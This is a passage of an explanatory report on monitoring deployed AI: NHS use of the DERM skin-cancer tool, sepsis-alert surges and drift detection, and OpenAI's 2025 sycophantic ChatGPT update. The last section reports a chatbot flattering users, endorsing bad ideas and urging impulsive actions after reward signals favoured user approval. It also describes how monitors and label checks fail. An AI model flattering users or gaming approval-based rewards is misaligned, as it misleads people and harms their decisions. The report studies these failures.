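Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked malignant, but other classifiers predicted the true diagnosis better, so using sensible cues did not guarantee accuracy. Some of Scanoma's errors were ones a doctor might also make. For example, it flagged a harmless lesion with dark, irregular pigment that the team's dermatologists said they would have biopsied. Another false alarm was much harder to defend because it came partly from a lack of grooves in the surrounding skin.

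The method can miss cues that people do not notice or cannot describe. It also shows that a feature can change a verdict, but not how many users received a wrong answer because of it.

### Planned follow-up in the NHS

The ink experiment and the audit both depended on researchers who chose to test someone else's software. The British company Skin Analytics instead monitors its own product, DERM, during its use in the National Health Service (NHS). According to Skin Analytics' *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK*, more than 230,000 NHS patients have used DERM since 2020.

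*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes how hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk used DERM. A family doctor refers a patient with a suspicious lesion, and a photographer or healthcare assistant takes a dermoscopic picture with a smartphone. DERM reports the most dangerous diagnosis whose threshold the lesion crosses, even if a harmless one is more likely. If any lesion crosses a threshold, a hospital dermatologist reviews the case. If DERM labels every lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway.

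The company then collected two kinds of label. For lesions that doctors biopsied, the laboratory result showed whether DERM had been right. For patients DERM would have discharged, a dermatologist working with the company reviewed the pictures within 48 hours and could send the patient to the hospital after all. Three dermatologists and an AI expert investigated any cancer found in this review or when a discharged patient came back. People use these results to judge whether DERM meets its targets and whether to release a new version, but DERM does not learn from them automatically.

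Between July 2021 and April 2022, the first of two versions of the model would have discharged 1,561 patients, but reviewers sent 583 of them on to the hospital, and 12 of those had skin cancer. The second version, in use until October 2022, would have discharged 1,783 patients. Reviewers sent on 734, none of whom had skin cancer.

The second version cleared 70% to 73% of harmless lesions, compared with 41% to 49% for the first. But it also missed more precancerous lesions and atypical moles. In Birmingham, it caught 87.4% of all lesions needing referral, down from 93.4%. None of the lesions it missed there was a cancer, so a report on cancer sensitivity alone would have shown only an improvement.

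### The newest figures

*Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, covers 150,854 patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. All the authors work for Skin Analytics, and the targets in the table are the company's own.

| Diagnosis | Confirmed cases | Sensitivity | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, including the earliest stage | 1,889 | 96.9% | 95% |
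| Invasive melanoma only | 1,041 | 98.1% | 95% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 98.1% | 95% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 97.9% | 90% |

DERM met every target. At 96.9% sensitivity, it still missed about 59 melanomas, although a dermatologist also reviewed every lesion in the analysis. It correctly cleared 87.1% of lesions that dermatologists judged benign by eye, but only 23.7% of those that proved benign after a biopsy. Evidently, DERM also tends to flag lesions that worry a dermatologist enough to biopsy them.

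The company also reports a *negative predictive value* of 99.9% for melanoma, meaning that 99.9% of the lesions DERM cleared were not melanomas. This measure depends heavily on how common the disease is. If *p* is the share of lesions that are melanomas, and specificity is the share of other lesions that the model clears, then

negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − p) / [specificity × (1 − p) + (1 − sensitivity) × p]

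With 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are correct) is 99.9% when 2% of lesions are melanomas and 98.2% when 20% are. In the company's data, about 2.1% of lesions with a known outcome were melanomas, so discharging everybody would have given a negative predictive value of 97.9%.

For the same reason, a favourable comparison with doctors can mislead. Philpott (2024), in *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics DERM AI melanoma tool*, gives negative predictive values of 99.8% for DERM and 98.9% for dermatologists seeing patients in person. The underlying report, *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, took the dermatologists' figure from a meta-analysis of other studies. If melanoma was more common among the patients in those studies, dermatologists as accurate as DERM would still have had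 a lower negative predictive value.

### Who checks the results

British regulators require manufacturers to monitor medical devices after sale but, as Thomas and colleagues note, do not specify what data to collect or how often. For DERM, some of these details come from NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use.

NICE's advisory committee at first recommended only further research. A review panel then found that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for judging early evidence, and in 2025 NICE conditionally recommended DERM for three years. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) makes the manufacturer responsible for ensuring that the data are collected and analysed. The manufacturer therefore still does most of the monitoring, but NICE checks progress every year and can withdraw its recommendation. In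 *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, NHS England also promised an independent group to advise on measures and study designs.

Hospitals may let DERM discharge patients without a dermatologist's review. NHS England suggests that new sites consider starting with reviews, then drop them once staff have confidence in the process. A clinician must still review the cases of patients with black or brown skin throughout the three years.

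This exception reflects how little evidence there is. In the Birmingham and West Suffolk data, only 94 lesions with a final diagnosis came from patients with the two darkest skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how it reacts to sun. One was a basal cell carcinoma, one was a very early cancer confined to the skin's surface, and one was precancerous. DERM referred all three, but three cases are too few to establish its sensitivity. NICE's *Committee discussion* says that the company's later data also showed no missed cancers in these patients, but that the numbers remained small.

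According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, the company's software automatically sends these patients to a clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them. The safeguard works only if staff record skin type. In Birmingham, skin type was missing for 63% of lesions assessed by the first version and 35% of those assessed by the second.

### Cancers among patients sent home

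Biopsies reveal DERM's false alarms much more reliably than its missed cancers, because doctors rarely biopsy a lesion that nobody suspects. The second review reveals some of those missed cancers, but the reviewer works from photographs and can make the same mistake as the software.

Suppose 1,000 patients have cancer and DERM flags 950 of them. A reviewer catches 30 of the other 50, in line with an estimate cited by NICE that review could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. The remaining 20 go into the records as benign lesions that DERM correctly cleared. The records then show 980 cancers, of which DERM flagged 950, so its measured sensitivity is 96.9% rather than the true 95%.

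The 2023–2025 analysis includes only lesions that a dermatologist reviewed, so it does not directly measure what happens to patients whom DERM discharges without that review. It also lacks a final outcome for 26,183 of the 116,419 lesions DERM assessed. As more hospitals drop dermatologist review, they will lose their main source of information about missed cancers.

The figures also cannot show which cues DERM relies on. Its rules of use exclude lesions hidden by hair, tattoos or scars, and staff use a standard lens, which should remove some of the distractions found in the audit. Routine checks caught a few pictures taken with an unapproved lens. But if ink appeared mainly on melanomas, a model that relied on it would still have high sensitivity. There is no evidence that DERM relies on ink, and testing for it would require an experiment like Winkler's.

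Some missed cancers are found when a patient returns. Thomas and colleagues calculated the whole service's sensitivity by counting a cancer as missed if the patient came back within six months of discharge. That leaves out patients who return later or seek care elsewhere. NICE asks people to report harm from any medical device to the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme, but somebody first has to connect the cancer with the earlier discharge. England's national cancer registry is a more systematic source, and NICE's evidence plan lists it among the databases that the company could use. Matching discharged patients against the registry could find later diagnoses without waiting for anyone to report them.

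## How hospital monitoring works, tested on the 2020 surge in sepsis alerts

Michigan Medicine learned of trouble with its sepsis alerts from complaints, whereas Skin Analytics had decided in advance how it would check DERM's results. In spring 2020, the hospital's inpatient wards were using the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, with the alert threshold set at 6. As COVID-19 patients arrived, nurses reported more alerts than they could handle. The hospital paused the alerts in April, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

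In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the rise was real and whether other hospitals had seen it too. They collected the model's scores from four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, and lined them up by the date of the first COVID-19 case. They counted at most one alert per patient per day. Between the week starting 21 days before the first case and the week starting 21 days after it, daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634.

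University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* gives two possible reasons for the surge in alerts. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker and more likely to set off an alert. The model may also have become less accurate, because COVID-19 patients differed from those in its training data. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, favour the second. They call the alerts "spurious" and argue that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Singh, a co-author, chaired the Michigan committee that switched the alerts off.

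The 24-hospital study came out four months after that letter and did not measure the alerts' accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the extra alerts were false. Wong and colleagues point out that even correct alerts might have had limited use, because hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

### A control chart of the alerts

A *control chart* is a simple way to notice a change without waiting for complaints. Staff plot a number every week and investigate when it leaves the range seen in earlier, ordinary weeks. A common rule puts the upper limit three standard deviations above the average:

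upper limit = average + 3 × standard deviation

If the number follows a normal distribution, it will land more than three standard deviations above or below its mean by chance about once in 370 weeks.

The weekly figures that Wong and colleagues published are enough for two such charts, one of the number of alerts and one of the share of patients with an alert. The baseline is the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case.

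| Week starting (days from first case) | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight earlier weeks | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0% |
| *Upper limit* | | *1,047* | *10.3%* |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | **10.6%** |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | **15.2%** |
| 21 | 6,634 | **1,363** | **20.5%** |
| 28 | 6,475 | **1,478** | **22.8%** |
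| 35 | 6,536 | **1,504** | **23.0%** |

The share crosses its limit in the week starting on day 7. The raw count falls five alerts short of its limit in the week starting on day 14 and crosses it the following week. A weekly average is complete only when the week ends, so the chart of the share would have raised an alarm on day 14, one to two weeks before Michigan paused its alerts. The chart of the raw count would have raised one on day 28, no earlier than the nurses did.

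The earlier alarm and the nurses' complaint had different causes. In the week starting on day 7, there were slightly fewer alerts than the week before, but the share rose because the hospitals were emptying. The chart detected a change in the mix of patients about two weeks before the extra work became obvious.

The cancelled operations can explain only part of the change. Even if none of the 3,525 patients missing by day 21 would have set off an alert, spreading the original 953 daily alerts over the remaining 6,634 patients would give a share of 14.4%. The actual share was 20.5%, so the cancellations account for less than half of the rise in the share. They account for none of the rise in the count, because removing patients cannot create alerts. The rest must have come from sicker patients, the model's response to COVID-19, or both.

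This is a favourable test of control charts because anyone drawing them now knows that a surge was coming and when the baseline should end. The result also depends on the formula for the limits. Another common method estimates ordinary variation from the average week-to-week change. It would lower the limit for the count to about 1,009, and the alarm would have come a week earlier. It would also lower the limit for the share, but the share would still have crossed it in the same week.

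Pooling 24 hospitals also smooths out much of the noise. An average hospital in the study had about 38 alerts a day, or 270 a week. If alerts arrived independently, chance alone would put a single hospital's limit about 18% above its average. The pooled share on day 7 was 17% above average, so many hospitals would have waited another week for an alarm. Some patients set off alerts on several consecutive days, which makes the weekly numbers even noisier. Wong and colleagues found that the share generally rose at larger hospitals and varied more at smaller ones.

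A hospital with many models also has to expect false alarms. With 100 charts updated weekly, the three-standard-deviation rule would produce about 14 a year by chance.

Even so, a chart with a lower limit would show a drop in alerts that would not prompt complaints. Nurses notice when a model alerts too often because each alert interrupts them. But if the model had stopped flagging septic patients during the pandemic, nobody would have received an alert to complain about.

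### Testing for drift without labels

An alert count uses only whether each patient triggered an alert. Tests for drift in a model's inputs or outputs can use much more of the data, and they can run on the day the data arrive because they don't require diagnoses.

Drift detection is best suited to faults that begin with a change in the data. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse after the hospital changed its data-management software. The new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. The supplement also cites Agniel and colleagues' finding that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time of the order was more predictive than the result. Adding a test to a routine bundle of orders could therefore raise patients' risk scores without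 any change in their health.

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The classifier was a research model for detecting 14 findings, and the team ran it on past images, not in live care.

Their most sensitive method works in three steps. First, a neural network compresses each X-ray into 512 numbers, and the method combines these with the classifier's 14 outputs. Second, a formula called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) measures how far a new batch of images differs from an old one. It uses a similarity score that is high for two nearly identical images and close to zero for very different ones:

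MMD² = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the batches

If the two batches come from the same source, an old and a new image are on average as similar as two old ones, and the result is close to zero. Third, the computer shuffles all the images into two random batches, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. If 20 of 999 shuffles give a result at least as large as the original, the p-value is (20 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.021. A hospital that sounds the alarm below 0.05 would investigate.

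The method detected the arrival of COVID-19 late, partly because each comparison used 30-day windows with another 30 days between them. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed during the first wave.

Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking accuracy is a poor way to notice that patients have changed. They are right, but the same result also weakens the case for drift detection, because if the classifier still ranked patients equally well, the alarm marked a change that did little harm to its performance. The stable AUROC does not fully rule out harm, though, because software produced the labels from radiologists' reports, and that software could itself have become less reliable when a new disease appeared.

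The method was more sensitive to some shifts than to others. The team simulated smaller shifts by replacing part of a 4,000-image batch with images from one patient group. Replacing 5% with images of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger the alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65. The researchers could not explain the difference. Sensitivity also depended on batch size. The test detected extra male patients once their images replaced 40% of a 4,000-image batch, but it never detected them in a 500-image batch. A large radiology service takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, whereas a small one needs months.

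An alarm also does not show that anything is wrong with the predictions. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, demonstrated this with two public research models for chest X-rays. The last layer of such a model turns 1,024 internal features, *h*, into its outputs, *z*:

z = Wh + b

The outputs are *Wh + b*, where *h* is the features, *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a set of constants. If a change *δ* in the features satisfies *Wδ* = 0, then *W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b*, so the outputs stay the same. The team constructed such changes and applied them to the features of real images. Every prediction stayed the same, but a monitor on the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs raised none.

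The researchers then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or darkening them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the output monitor in 52%. The shift in the average predicted probability, also an output measure, best predicted how much the models' probabilities had worsened, though other signals did better for other kinds of error. Both models performed below the minimum the team had set in advance, so the percentages may not apply to good clinical products, but the algebra applies to any model with such a last layer.

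Output monitoring is therefore the better guide to whether a change matters, but input monitoring may give earlier warning of changes that have not yet affected the outputs. Neither can show whether accuracy has risen or fallen, because measuring accuracy requires knowing which patients were actually ill.

### Checking predictions against labels

The most direct form of monitoring compares the model's predictions with later diagnoses. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives a rule for raising an alarm when current performance is lower than performance at validation by more than an agreed margin. It is difficult to collect enough cases to distinguish a real fall from chance.

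Suppose a sepsis model normally catches 60% of cases and the hospital wants to know if that falls to 50%. The number of true cases it needs is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the usual sensitivity and p₁ the reduced one. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% (counting changes in either direction), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With 0.60 and 0.50, the answer is (0.96 + 0.42)² / 0.01, or about 190 cases.

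Michigan's 2021 validation study found about 55 septic hospitalizations a week. The table compares a hospital with that many to a hospital with only one a week.

| What the hospital wants to detect | True cases needed | At 55 cases a week | At one case a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall from 60% to 50%, usual figure already known | 190 | 3.5 weeks | 3.7 years |
| The same fall, comparing two periods | 390 in each period | 7 weeks each | 7.5 years each |
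| Fall from 60% to 55%, usual figure already known | 760 | 14 weeks | 15 years |

Halving the size of the fall quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. Looking for a problem in one group of patients is just as slow. If the group makes up a tenth of the septic patients, even the large hospital needs about eight months to collect enough cases for the first row. A small hospital cannot monitor sensitivity on its own in any useful time and would have to pool its data with other hospitals.

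Staff cannot find the 190 cases by reviewing alerts alone. If 7% of hospitalizations involve sepsis, as at Michigan, they would have to review about 2,700 records. At ten minutes each, that would take a clinician 450 hours.

Hospitals can save that time by using automatic labels such as billing codes, but these can change even when patients' health does not. Finlayson and colleagues' supplement cites research on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, which introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost overnight, and the recorded death rate fell. A monitor that used those codes would have shown a sharp change in accuracy even though neither the model nor anyone's health had changed.

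Manual labels can also mislead when the sample being reviewed no longer matches the hospital's patients. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and reviewers check 90 men and 10 women every month because that was once the mix of patients. They find an error rate of 9.2%. If the hospital's patients become 90% women, the true rate rises to 18.8%, but a sample with the old mix still gives 9.2%. Kore and colleagues describe a case like this as a reason to run drift detection alongside label checks, since a drift alarm would alert reviewers to change their sample.

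The choice of measure also matters. Guan and colleagues describe research on seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years, in which the models continued to rank patients well but their *calibration* got worse, meaning that the predicted percentages no longer matched how often patients fell ill. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk each and 20 fall ill, it has understated the risk by half, and a doctor who treats everyone above a fixed risk would treat too few patients. The AUROC does not detect this error because it depends only on the order of the scores.

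Checking often creates its own errors. A hospital that runs a fresh 5% test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want hospitals to use formal tests with known error rates. Their test for lost performance has the null hypothesis

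M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

where M₀ is performance before release, M₁ is performance now, and τ is the loss the hospital is willing to accept. This forces the hospital to decide beforehand how bad is too bad. The paper leaves the shortage of labels as an open problem, and that shortage, more than the choice of test, is what makes the waits in the table so long.

When a hospital confirms that a model's performance has fallen, it usually retrains the model. In *Assessing the effects of data drift*, Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues (2022) simulated this for sepsis models using records from four hospitals. In a scenario that included the pandemic, a tree-based model ended with an AUROC of 0.811 without retraining and 0.868 with it. When they changed the definition of sepsis partway through, for most of the simulation the model retrained on a mixture of old and new labels performed worse than the one that was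 not retrained. Retraining helped only after they relabelled all the old data. The researchers worked for a company that developed sepsis software, and the results for a second type of model were mixed. Still, the result is plausible, because a model retrained on wrong labels learns their mistakes.

### Why a wrong label passes both checks

The sepsis model's main fault was its label, which recorded the sepsis that doctors had recognised and billed for. Neither kind of monitoring would have exposed this.

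Drift detection compares the present with the past. If a model has failed to flag unrecognised sepsis since its first day, that behaviour is part of the baseline, and there is no change to detect.

Checks against labels fail for another reason. In an invented example, a hospital has 100 septic patients a month. The model flags 80% of the patients doctors recognise as septic and 10% of the ones they miss. In the second month, the doctors are overworked and miss more cases.

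| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients whom doctors recognise | 60 | 40 |
| … of whom the model flags | 48 | 32 |
| Septic patients whom doctors miss | 40 | 60 |
| … of whom the model flags | 4 | 6 |
| Sensitivity measured against billing records | 48/60 = 80% | 32/40 = 80% |
| True sensitivity | 52/100 = 52% | 38/100 = 38% |

The measured figure of 80% is too high in the first month and stays the same in the second, while the model's real usefulness drops by more than a quarter. The calculation leaves out the 20 patients who went from recognised to missed, so a larger sample would only make the hospital more confident in the 80%.

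Drift detection might well miss the second month's change, though it could in theory pick it up, because the model flags only 14 fewer septic patients. At the rates in the 2021 Michigan study, the model would flag about 250 patients in total at a hospital with 100 septic patients, and chance alone moves a count that size by about 16 from month to month.

To find the fault, the hospital needs a label that does not depend on what the treating doctors thought. It could ask other clinicians to review a random sample of patients who had neither an alert nor a sepsis diagnosis. In the first month of the example, this group has about 1,160 patients, 36 of whom have sepsis, so reviewers should find about six cases in a sample of 200. That many missed cases would be hard to reconcile with a reported sensitivity of 80%. The reviewers could still miss some, because they rely on tests that the treating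 doctors ordered, and doctors order fewer tests when they don't suspect sepsis.

### When staff act on the alerts

Even a good label becomes harder to interpret once doctors respond to the model's alerts. Suppose 50 patients on a ward would deteriorate without any alerts. The model flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50, so its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 40%.

Now the staff treat everyone the model flags and prevent half of the 40 deteriorations. The records show 30 patients who deteriorated, of whom the model had flagged 20. Its measured sensitivity is 67% and its positive predictive value is 20%. The model looks worse, even though its predictions are as good as before and 20 people are better off. If the treatment had worked every time, the measured sensitivity would be zero. A developer who retrained the model on these records would train it to classify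 the patients it had helped as never having been at risk.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because an alert can prompt the antibiotics and blood cultures that Sepsis-3 counts as signs of infection. People may also come to rely on the software. Finlayson and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists using computer-aided detection for mammograms became less sensitive themselves. The combined performance of doctor and model can then fall while the model's accuracy stays the same.

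Hospitals can avoid these problems with a silent period, in which the model calculates scores but nobody sees them, so they cannot affect treatment. Mass General Brigham and Tufts did this in their trials of the second sepsis model. Finlayson and colleagues recommend a silent period when a hospital introduces a model to a new setting. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI for sepsis after abdominal surgery, adds that it can test whether the data arrive in time and how many alerts staff would receive. A pause like Michigan's can serve the same purpose if the software keeps calculating scores.

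But a silent period measures only how well the model predicts, not whether its alerts help patients, and its results start to go out of date once the alerts go live. It also doesn't correct a bad label. In the example above, a silent model checked against billing records would still get 80%.

A hospital can answer both questions at once by showing alerts for a random group of patients and hiding them for the rest. Outcomes among patients whose alerts are hidden show how well the model predicts. Comparing the two groups shows whether the alerts help. The MetroHealth trial made this comparison and found that patients received antibiotics sooner with the alerts.

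If a hospital with 55 septic patients a week hides alerts for a tenth of its patients, it needs about eight months to collect the 190 cases for the first row of the earlier table. Hiding alerts for half of them would cut this to seven weeks, but many doctors would object to withholding a warning they believe in. That objection is weaker when nobody knows whether the warnings work. In 2021, Wong and colleagues wrote that earlier sepsis warning systems had not reliably improved outcomes, citing a 2019 randomized evaluation by Downing and colleagues.

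### What hospitals report doing

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey of hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed it for the federal health department in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, and found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records. Of these, 79% did some evaluation or monitoring after introducing a model, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% did not know.

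*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same survey and found that 53% of hospitals monitored most or all of their models. The difference probably arises because it also counted hospitals whose models were not part of the record system. It examined three practices: testing accuracy on local patients, testing for bias, and monitoring after introduction. About a third of hospitals did none of the three for most of their models, and more than a quarter of that group had already added generative AI to their record systems.

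These figures probably overstate how well hospitals monitor their models. Only about half of the invited hospitals responded, though the researchers weighted the answers to represent the rest, and a single person answered for each hospital. The published categories also do not separate kinds of monitoring, so a hospital that counts its alerts once a year and one that reviews a random sample of charts every month could both answer yes.

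Resources seem to make a large difference to whether hospitals test models on their own patients. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) reports on an earlier *Health Affairs* study by Nong and colleagues, which used the 2023 round of the survey. Hospitals were more likely to do this testing if they had built models themselves, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system. Nong and colleagues suggested that others might skip it because of cost, a lack of technical staff or a belief that nobody required it. In the 2024 survey, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their record system. These hospitals did not choose the models' labels and may not know what they are.

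Manufacturers do not reliably make up for gaps in hospital monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

There is less recent evidence, but it supports the same conclusion. *Validation and Trust* (2026), from the Pittsburgh hospital group UPMC, summarises a report by UPMC's Center for Connected Medicine and KLAS Research. The report found significant gaps in how health systems validate and test AI, but it drew on little more than two dozen health system leaders, too few for a national estimate. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, concludes that researchers have argued enough for monitoring and now need to show how to do it. Unanswered questions include which measurements should trigger action and how to check a model when labels are late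 or scarce.

Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to make it easy for clinicians to report when a model behaves oddly, and to tell clinicians what happened to each report. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own to monitor generative AI. It suggests that developers track drift and technical stability while hospitals track how the product affects care, but notes that neither may be able to see the other's data.

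ECRI, the patient-safety organisation helping the FDA monitor AI devices, now accepts reports of AI problems through its existing system for device problems, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in November 2026 that reports had begun to arrive. He also doubted that a clinician's quick glance at each result offers much protection unless the hospital measures how often such glances catch errors.

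Schabacker also advised hospitals to settle the question "Who has the authority?" before they introduce a tool. Someone has to be able to override a result at once, suspend the tool across a ward, and decide when it is safe to restart. In April 2020, Michigan's AI committee had the authority to switch the alerts off, and it did so within weeks without first establishing whether they were wrong.

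## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to its chatbot ChatGPT in about five days, whereas Michigan Medicine took weeks to switch off its sepsis alerts. The fault was *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear by praising them, endorsing their mistakes or abandoning a correct answer when they object.

The update changed GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users complained right away. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).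 That New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

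### How several reward signals become one

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several *reward signals* to score each response. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI has not published its formula, but the simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum:

total reward = w₁ × signal₁ + w₂ × signal₂ + …

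Suppose a user asks about a bad business idea, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. A primary signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. A signal built from user ratings scores them 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weights (primary, user ratings) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The primary signal scores the frank answer higher in both rows, but in the second row its weight is too small to decide the outcome. Several small changes can together have the same effect. If the frank answer leads by 0.18 and each of two changes cuts the lead by 0.10, either change alone leaves it ahead, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02.

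This resembles OpenAI's explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

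The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal, which would have tested it directly. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes later research that gives this some support. Some models agreed more even when the researchers added random text from synthetic conversations, so the length of a conversation may matter as well as what it reveals about the user.

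The update probably strengthened a tendency the model already had. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objected was largely absent before *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and present in every version after it.

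Of the four faults, this one is best described as a proxy target. A thumbs-up stood in for a helpful answer, much as cost stood in for illness in the care-management algorithm. This reward signal changed the advice people received, though reward signals can also spread something as trivial as a verbal habit.

### What each check showed before launch

OpenAI put the update through several kinds of check:

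| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness on fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No obstacle to launch |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought its behaviour slightly off |
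| Small user trial | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences, and usage | Positive |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so testing for it was feasible.

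Accounts of the expert testing differ. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. In either case, people who used the model noticed a problem the scores did not show.

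OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial liked it. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows the industry, wrote in the commentary *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the "biggest miss" was the company's decision to follow the automated tests and the trial over its testers' judgment.

### Why the user trial could not reveal the fault

The trial was an *A/B test*, in which the company gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily.

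Approval can rise for two reasons:

change in approval = effect of better or worse help + effect of more flattery

Suppose an update makes the model slightly less helpful, which lowers users' approval by 2 points, and more flattering, which raises it by 5. The trial shows only the net gain of 3 points. A trial with ten times as many users would measure that gain more precisely but would not separate the two effects. OpenAI had used users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked.

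Counting return visits does not solve this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model rated its responses more highly, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again than those who used a non-sycophantic one. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. When the study appeared in *Science*, Fortune (2026) quoted its warning that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement".

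Some evidence suggests that people's taste for flattery has a limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions, such as how to invest or share money, with and without a chatbot's advice. They found a chatbot instructed to be extra sycophantic slightly less useful than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance. These results are compatible with the first study, which compared flattery with no flattery rather than ordinary flattery with more of it.

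A limit of this kind might explain the backlash, but then the trial should have shown some displeasure too. Perhaps it didn't because trial results are averages, while complaints come from the most annoyed users. If one user in 10,000 complains publicly, 500 million users produce 50,000 complaints and a trial of 100,000 users produces ten.

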